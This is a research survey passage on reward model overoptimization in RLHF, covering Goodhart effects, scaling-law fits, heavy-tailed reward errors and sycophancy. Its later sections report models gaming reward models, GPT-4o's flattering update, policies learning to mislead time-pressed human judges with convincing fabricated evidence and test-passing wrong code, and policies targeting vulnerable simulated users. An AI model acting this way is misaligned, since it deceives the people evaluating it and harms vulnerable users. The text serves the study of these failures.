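The prediction that Gao and colleagues made about retraining the reward model on fresh judgments follows from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, with the same constants each time. Adding up the rounds gives:

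R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the same distance d into k rounds raises gold reward by βd log k compared with a single round. With illustrative values of α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 10, gold reward is 0.8 after one round, 3.6 after two and 6.3 after four. The α term doesn't change, which is why the regressional loss should remain. Gao and colleagues note that adding rounds can't increase the gain indefinitely, because the formula fails when the rounds become very short.

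Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) later ran four rounds of RLHF. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, the gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. This broadly fits the prediction, but it isn't a clean test. The formula assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances add together, while their most robust version kept adding training data and restarted the policy each round.

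### What the curves leave open

A formula can fit the average gold reward perfectly and still be compatible with quite different failures. Suppose ordinary responses earn a gold reward of αd, as they would if noise were the only problem, while exploits earn zero and make up a share βd/α of the selected responses. The average gold reward is then αd(1 − βd/α), which equals the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, exploits would make up half of the selected responses at the peak and 63% at n = 60,000. The average at the peak would be the same if there were no exploits and every response earned half the gold reward it would earn if noise were the only problem.

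The share of exploits doesn't have to grow in exactly this way, but a mix of easy and hard loopholes across many prompts could produce roughly this pattern. Readers would need the spread of gold rewards or the responses themselves to settle the matter, but Gao and colleagues published only averages and the answers to a single riddle. When a reader in the forum thread asked what heavily optimized responses looked like, one author replied that the team had not done much qualitative analysis.

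The α term is also hard to interpret. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that its confidence on held-out pairs matched the gold model's as closely as possible. If Gaussian noise were the only error, this rescaling should already correct for it, and proxy and gold reward should rise roughly together. Any remaining gap may include systematic error as well as noise. In the forum thread, another reader doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly into terms. One of the paper's authors replied that part of regressional Goodhart can be isolated cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

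*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides some independent support for the extremal explanation of β. It treats overoptimization as a mismatch between the responses a reward model was trained on and the responses it later has to score. Retraining the reward model on its old comparisons, weighted to reflect what the current policy tends to write, improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. Since reweighting adds no new human judgments, at least part of the original error probably came from the mismatch. But reweighting might also weaken a specific loophole, so the improvement doesn't rule out exploitation.

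Unfamiliar responses can't be the only reason quality starts to fall. Stiennon and colleagues also optimized summaries for ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. ROUGE has no training data, so no summary can fall outside its training range. It leaves out most of what makes a summary good, and optimizing for it eventually makes those qualities worse. A reward model could have the same defect in addition to its errors on unfamiliar responses.

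Noise in the labels may also matter more than the split between α and β suggests. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared three sources of preference labels in *AlpacaFarm*. Performance rose and then fell as optimization increased, both with human labels and with simulated labels that mixed 13 AI annotators and added random errors. With labels from one consistent GPT-4 annotator, performance didn't fall within the range they tested. A single human label disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the consistent GPT-4 annotator.

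A likely reason is that random labeling mistakes become fixed errors in a reward model's scores once it is trained on them. A policy can move toward fixed errors, but not toward noise that is redrawn each time. If so, unreliable labels could add to the eventual decline as well as reduce the initial gain. Noisy labels aren't necessary for a decline, since Gao and colleagues used labels without noise and gold reward still fell. But their proxies were much smaller than the gold model, which may have produced errors of a different kind.

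Using a reward model in place of people also leaves out errors in human judgment. The 2023 version adds that the set-up can only give a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy gets closer in size to the gold model. One reason is that reward models tend to share errors, and an error shared by the proxy and gold models doesn't widen the gap between their scores. The general shape of the curve is probably not an artifact of the set-up, since Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with human judges, but the exact constants are less likely to carry over.

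The result on policy size is the most direct evidence about exploitation. If policies were exploiting specific flaws that take skill to use, the gap between proxy and gold reward should have been larger for the more capable policy, but it wasn't. This is evidence against skilled exploitation in these experiments, but it comes from only two policies, which differ fivefold in size. It is also compatible with flaws so simple that both policies found them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested four policy sizes on creative writing. The largest policy peaked earliest when the evaluator reasoned before giving a verdict, but larger policies did better when it gave only a verdict.

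## Do later scaling studies confirm the smooth picture?

Gao and colleagues used one family of models and one kind of gold reward, so their curves might have been specific to that set-up, but other researchers have since found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), for instance, reproduces it with OPT models under PPO, using a proxy reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. These results leave little doubt about the shape of the average curve. Its cause is harder to establish, but some later experiments help because they remove the evaluator from training or change the distribution of its scores without changing its ranking of responses.

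### A decline without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preference comparisons without building a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It relies on a fact about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(reward / λ)

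Solving for the reward gives λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the starting one, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO treats this quantity as an implicit reward and trains the policy to give preferred responses a higher implicit reward than rejected ones. In the standard offline version, the comparisons come from a fixed dataset. The policy doesn't generate responses to be scored during training, so it can't find a loophole by chance and be rewarded for it.

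In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether quality still eventually falls. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty weights. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate generally rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, although the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. With loose penalties, the best results often came after a quarter of one pass through the data, so the decline doesn't depend on seeing the same examples repeatedly.

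Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of KL divergence, fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, did about as well. The data therefore support d as the natural scale for the curve without favoring either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between them has the same loss as one that gives almost all of it to C, which nobody rated, and splits the rest evenly. In a small simulated environment, all three methods moved probability onto sequences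 that were absent from the data, which is extremal Goodhart without an evaluator to exploit.

When Rafailov and colleagues tried to predict the implicit reward from length alone, length also explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger two. The smallest model also overoptimized almost immediately. If the decline came from skilled exploitation, we would expect the opposite. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference but that larger reward models did better. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so the advantage of larger models may be the same effect. Length wasn't the whole problem, because correcting for it changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

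### When a few responses carry huge errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They show that whether a KL penalty can limit the damage from this error depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The chance of an error above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows if the tail is light, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy.

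If the error is light-tailed and unrelated to utility, and utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without bound as the developer loosens the KL penalty. But if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, while providing no more utility than that policy does. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

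An example shows why. Suppose a policy behaves normally except that it puts 10/t of its probability on responses whose error exceeds t. This raises average proxy reward by at least about 10, whatever t is. The table gives the KL divergence this requires for a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and for an exponential tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Error exceeds | Share of responses | KL cost with the heavy tail (nats) | KL cost with the exponential tail (nats) |
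|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, enormous errors are common enough that the policy can reach its proxy reward through ever fewer responses, with almost no KL divergence. Nearly all of its responses stay the same, so average utility barely changes. With the exponential tail, the KL divergence required never drops much below 10 nats.

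Kwa and colleagues get the same result without an agent, using a filter that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, the average utility of the responses that pass returns to the starting level as the threshold rises. Heavy-tailed noise can therefore eliminate the gain by itself, which Gaussian noise can't do. The theorem shows that harmful policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let both reward and divergence grow. If a developer caps the divergence instead, they expect little or no gain in utility.

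They then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments), and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly Gaussian, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used a search method that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored about 1.9 above the average, and the chat model would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using that sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by about 0.02.

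Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though they don't prove it. If the errors were also independent of utility, Gao and colleagues shouldn't have seen gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are related. They give an example in which harder selection lowers average gold reward, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In the example, gold reward follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator correctly scores responses whose gold reward is below −1 or above 1, but it adds Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the mediocre ones in between. Responses with a proxy score above 1 have an average gold reward of 0.74, but those above 3 average only 0.34, because 97% of them are mediocre responses whose scores were raised by error.

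The heavy-tailed case can also get worse when the error and the goal are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the goal averages 1 and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the goal falls to zero, its minimum, instead of returning to its average. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a large error is then a stronger sign that the goal is low.

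In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested heavy tails by training policies. They took a small proxy reward model and raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping its sign. This stretches the extremes but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-n would pick the same answers. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, proxy reward generally kept rising while gold reward rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a rare response much more likely more heavily, prevented the collapse. The collapse can't come from a new loophole in the evaluator's ranking, since the ranking didn't change. But the tail may not be the only cause, because the transformation also changes the size of the rewards relative to the penalty.

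Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but in their second experiment a heavy tail appeared during training. They trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by passing tokens to it directly, which can earn high scores for meaningless text. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian, while an outside reward model's rating of the same outputs rose and then fell. Exploitation produced the heavy tail in this case, so measurements on random tokens or ordinary text, like most of those by Kwa and colleagues, could miss a tail that appears only after a policy has searched for high scores.

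### Errors that reward models share

Another way to learn about the errors is to train several reward models on the same task and see where they disagree. If one model overrates a response by chance, the others probably won't. A cautious rule, such as taking the lowest score, will then remove the error, but it won't remove an error that all the models share.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a set-up close to Gao and colleagues'. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, eliminated overoptimization even with noisy labels. Averaging the scores did not eliminate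 it when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance. Much of the overoptimization in this set-up therefore came from chance errors in training that differed between reward models.

The results with human preference data were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. At the largest size, summaries chosen by an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining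 runs beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Reinforcement learning still amplified the errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. The share of an assistant's answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% to roughly half, and summaries doubled in length. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead rewarded summaries for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. The human raters had given no reason to favor lists, which were about equally common among the answers they preferred and rejected, but the reward models had all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

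Eisenstein and colleagues call these reward hacks, which is true in the broad sense. But they look more like causal or extremal Goodhart than a policy exploiting a specific flaw, since training pushed common stylistic features far beyond their usual range. The experiment also bears on how much to trust a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, a larger reward model they had trained on the same preference data as the proxies and a general language model that had never seen those data. The second judge detected more reward hacking, as we would expect if the first shared some of the proxies' errors.

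### How much gain a preference dataset can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Either can be the bottleneck. A larger K lets the policy be more selective when there is plenty of data, but it doesn't help when there is little, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to tell the best responses apart.

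They derive the formula from a simple selection problem. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so it can't do better on average than the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws. A separate argument limits what a policy can gain from a given divergence. Together they give an upper bound on the gain:

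σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If σ and p are both 1 and K isn't the limiting factor, the bound is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the bound by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with a well-chosen set of comparisons, a policy can come within a constant factor of this bound. Random errors in the labels change the constant but not the form of the law.

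Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 1,000 real user prompts. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a fixed 4-billion-parameter policy and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n, then fitted a straight line in √log M to these peaks.

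The fit was close. R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, was 0.97 to 0.99 with clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, R² was 0.992 for √log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M itself, so gains grow very slowly with data.

The case for the square root is weaker. Plain log M gave 0.990 in the same test, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. Statistical tests couldn't distinguish between the two for that proxy, although they favored √log M for the larger ones with clean labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a linear function of log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and √log M from 2.5 to 3.6. The fits also test only the dependence on data. For the dependence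 on K, Aouad and colleagues cite the √KL rise that Gao and colleagues measured.

They conclude that optimizing a reward model resembles picking the best of a series of Gaussian draws using noisy comparisons. The law held even though the gold rewards weren't quite Gaussian, since all four prompts they examined had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. This is the strongest support so far for the regressional picture, in which limited information about quality determines how much selection can improve it.

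However, the design could hardly have detected exploitation. The study takes the peak for each proxy and discards everything after it, which is where exploits would lower gold reward. The policy is also never trained. Best-of-n picks from a fixed pool of responses, and the study's other method, which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, only reweights the same pool. If the policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a particular exploit in any one response, that exploit has only an 8% chance of appearing among 8,192 responses. Reinforcement learning could make it common once it had earned reward. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

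### Studies that train the policy

Policies that do learn behave less regularly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaces the usual KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. KL divergence grew steadily without immediate collapse in the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at a similar divergence. Neither KL divergence alone nor model size predicted the decline. Training may be less stable without a penalty for leaving the starting policy than it was in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so this result limits how far their curves generalize more than it refutes them.

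A policy's training history can also matter. In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even though the reward model had since improved. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable. Gao and colleagues' formula for the benefit of retraining has no term for damage that persists in the policy.

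Raychev and colleagues give the most detailed recent evidence from trained policies. Their policies wrote new pairs of stories throughout training, and a judge model picked the better story in each pair. The gold measure was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with the gold model on human-written stories, but policies trained by judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Accuracy did not reliably predict policy quality even within a single judge's training, where a version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

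Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization. Raychev and colleagues found evidence against any such simple rule, although they measured accuracy instead of loss and trained the two types of judge by different methods. How well a judge holds up evidently depends on where it makes mistakes as well as how many it makes.

Raychev and colleagues also examined the stories and found that in one run, when the policy's gold rating peaked, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A trick shared by high-scoring outputs is one sign of exploitation, but here the gold model also rated the stories highly. The opening may be a harmless habit, or it may exploit a weakness that the judge and the gold model share. A shared weakness is plausible because both came from the same model family and the gold model had labeled the judge's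 training data. A different, much larger model compared stories from the two kinds of training and preferred those from policies trained with judges that answered immediately in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

Human ratings could help settle such cases, but they are rare in this research. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization relied on synthetic gold rewards, partly because human evaluation is too slow to follow a policy through training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences but also used models to judge the results. Much of the direct evidence that people see the same decline therefore comes from older work, such as the summarization experiments by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues.

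## Is sycophancy a biased measurement or exploitation of human raters?

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is the best-studied failure that may begin with errors in human judgment. Synthetic gold rewards leave out these errors.

There are two accounts of how sycophancy arises. On the biased-measurement account, raters slightly prefer agreement, the reward model learns this preference, and optimization amplifies it. That would be causal Goodhart if agreement accompanies good answers without making them better, and extremal Goodhart once training pushes agreement past its usual range. On the exploitation account, the policy learns what a given rater can be made to accept and produces that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* supports the biased-measurement account. It groups sycophancy with wordiness as a surface feature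 that training amplifies, and puts manipulation of a judge in a separate category.

If sycophancy is exploitation of human raters, it should change with the individual rater, increase with the model's ability, and go beyond anything the preference data would teach. The preference data alone should be enough to explain sycophancy if the cause is biased measurement.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

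To test whether human preferences encourage this, they took 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then weighted the features to predict which response the crowdworker had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

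Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors that raters would prefer a response, though not always the strongest. The effect was mild, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Users are sometimes right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model grade both how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this to hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two models' answers to their own prompts, and in Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compare four answers at a time. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the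 share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, raters favored agreement mainly where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement in general. This would be causal Goodhart without any fault in the raters. Chatbot Arena looks more biased, perhaps because its voters are judging replies to their own claims. The bias therefore depends on who rates and what they are asked to judge. But this audit examined only labels, and no one trained a model on them to measure how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

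### What optimization does with a mild preference

Training can greatly amplify a small preference for agreement. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing response to an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. A standard reward model represents this as a reward difference of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy formula used to derive DPO multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11. A policy that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time before training would agree with them 74% of the time afterward.

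But agreeing with a mistaken user also makes an answer less truthful, and raters dislike that. If the loss of truthfulness lowers the reward by 0.2, the policy ends up agreeing only 27% of the time. If it lowers the reward by 0.3, agreement falls to 12%. These values are illustrative, but they show why a real bias toward agreement can produce more sycophancy in one setting and less in another.

Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects of this kind when they optimized against the reward model used to train Claude 2. They applied best-of-n, with n up to 32, to responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Stronger selection made the answers less dependent on what the user believed and less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat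 such mistakes and to tailor its feedback on a text to whether the user claimed to like it.

Both cases used the same reward model but different starting policies and prompts, so the reward model alone didn't determine the direction. It still pulled toward agreement. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the conversation that the reward model scored, best-of-n consistently chose less sycophantic responses than it did without the request.

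Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the amplification more cleanly by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, against AI judges with written grading rubrics. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasized the value and another that emphasized its opposite. After 10 training steps, models trained on the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. At 1,000 steps, it was positive for all 20 values.

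The biased-measurement account predicts this steady growth without assuming that the policy has any information about its judge. Some of the rubrics explicitly rewarded sycophancy. The one for social harmony, for example, rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The effect was still small, although the researchers had searched for values likely to favor sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

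### Sycophancy before preference training

An early result seemed to link sycophancy to ability. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) gave models short biographies in which users stated their views, then asked them multiple-choice questions on politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models chose the user's preferred answer more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so on more than 90% of the philosophy and language-research questions.

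Sycophancy grew with model size, as the exploitation account predicts, but models that had received no reinforcement learning scored about as high as those that had. A model that has only learned to predict text can't have learned to exploit a rater. It may have learned that conversations tend to continue in line with the views already expressed in them, and larger models learn such patterns better.

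Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tracked this and two other tests of sycophancy through each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the opinion test, where 50% would be neutral, the models agreed with users 71% to 72% of the time before post-training and 92% to 94% at the end. Preference training added 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3, 2.2 for OLMo 3 and nothing for SmolLM3. OLMo 3's largest single increase, 11.7 points, came later, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and is hard to attribute to raters' preference for agreement.

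Across the three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations had already brought each model's sycophancy score to at least 92% of its level after preference training.

This weakens any account in which sycophancy starts with raters, but it doesn't rule one out. Frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so they could have passed on a rater bias. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three model families, the preferred responses in the preference data activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. The models' preference training used DPO or a close variant, so the results provide little evidence about policies that generate responses and receive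 ratings for them during training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of sycophancy in a deployed product. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

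The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

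OpenAI's testing missed the problem for a reason that fits the biased-measurement account. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The update had added the same kind of feedback to training, so these ratings shared the training signal's bias and couldn't reveal it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released it.

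Neither account suggests that GPT-4o had learned to win over particular people. OpenAI saw some cases where memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. The simplest explanation is that giving more weight to a biased signal made the model more agreeable in general. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the share of the sycophancy due to user ratings is unknown.

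### Convincing evaluators who are short of time

Raters can also favor a false answer because they can't tell that it is false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and produced persuasive responses that endorsed them, using a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts. The Claude 2 reward model scored these responses higher than brief, correct replies 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored them higher 45% of the time even against correct replies that explained the user's error. Crowdworkers without internet access generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery doesn't account for their mistakes, because they were judging responses to someone else's belief.

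Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this worse. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs for competition-style problems. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because people checking programs in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests.

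Thirty-five people then had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had up to ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which outputs came from the trained model. Correctness barely changed after training, but the judges approved more outputs in all three set-ups.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
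|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing, and it no longer argued for one answer and then drifted to the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which pushed the judges to rely on tests instead of reading the code. Its wrong programs often passed every test that a judge wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set, while the original model's program passed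 58.3% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the judges accepted far fewer additional wrong outputs than after training on the flawed rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused most of the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

This looks more like exploitation than anything in the preference data on agreement does, but it isn't evidence that the policy models its raters. The judges took no part in training the policies, which learned to satisfy a fixed reward whose weaknesses the judges happened to share. In the programming task, the researchers had built the reward to resemble the judges' method. A policy rewarded only for passing easy tests will produce programs that pass easy tests, including those the judges write.

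The reading results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training cut off the passages so early that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models saw no passage at all. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't identify correct answers, so training could only make the answers sound more plausible. When Chandna et al. reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

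They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both models. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original had stayed near 50%. In another run, they kept the newer model and prompts but again omitted the text that the original had left out. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising proxy reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the choice of model or prompt also affected whether reward hacking appeared.

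Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents, and that truncation is common in training software. They also pointed out that they had never prompted or trained the models to deceive anyone. That is a fair defense against the charge that they built in the deception, but it doesn't justify calling the method a standard training pipeline, since the human judges had the passage and the reward models didn't.

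Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut off. The evidence still supports a narrower conclusion, that training can teach the policy to be persuasive instead of correct when neither the policy nor the evaluator has the information needed to get a task right. The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the evidence from user ratings stronger than the evidence from paid annotators.

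### Adapting to the individual

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

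A general bias toward agreement can't explain that result. Suppose a manipulative response earns 1 point from a vulnerable user and loses 1 point with anyone else, while an ordinary response earns nothing. Manipulating everyone would average −0.96 points per user, and manipulating only the vulnerable 2% would average +0.02. A policy therefore gains from manipulation only if it can tell the two groups apart. This dependence on information about the evaluator indicates that the policy represents the weakness it exploits. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on user ratings can produce this behavior but doesn't measure how often it does so in products.

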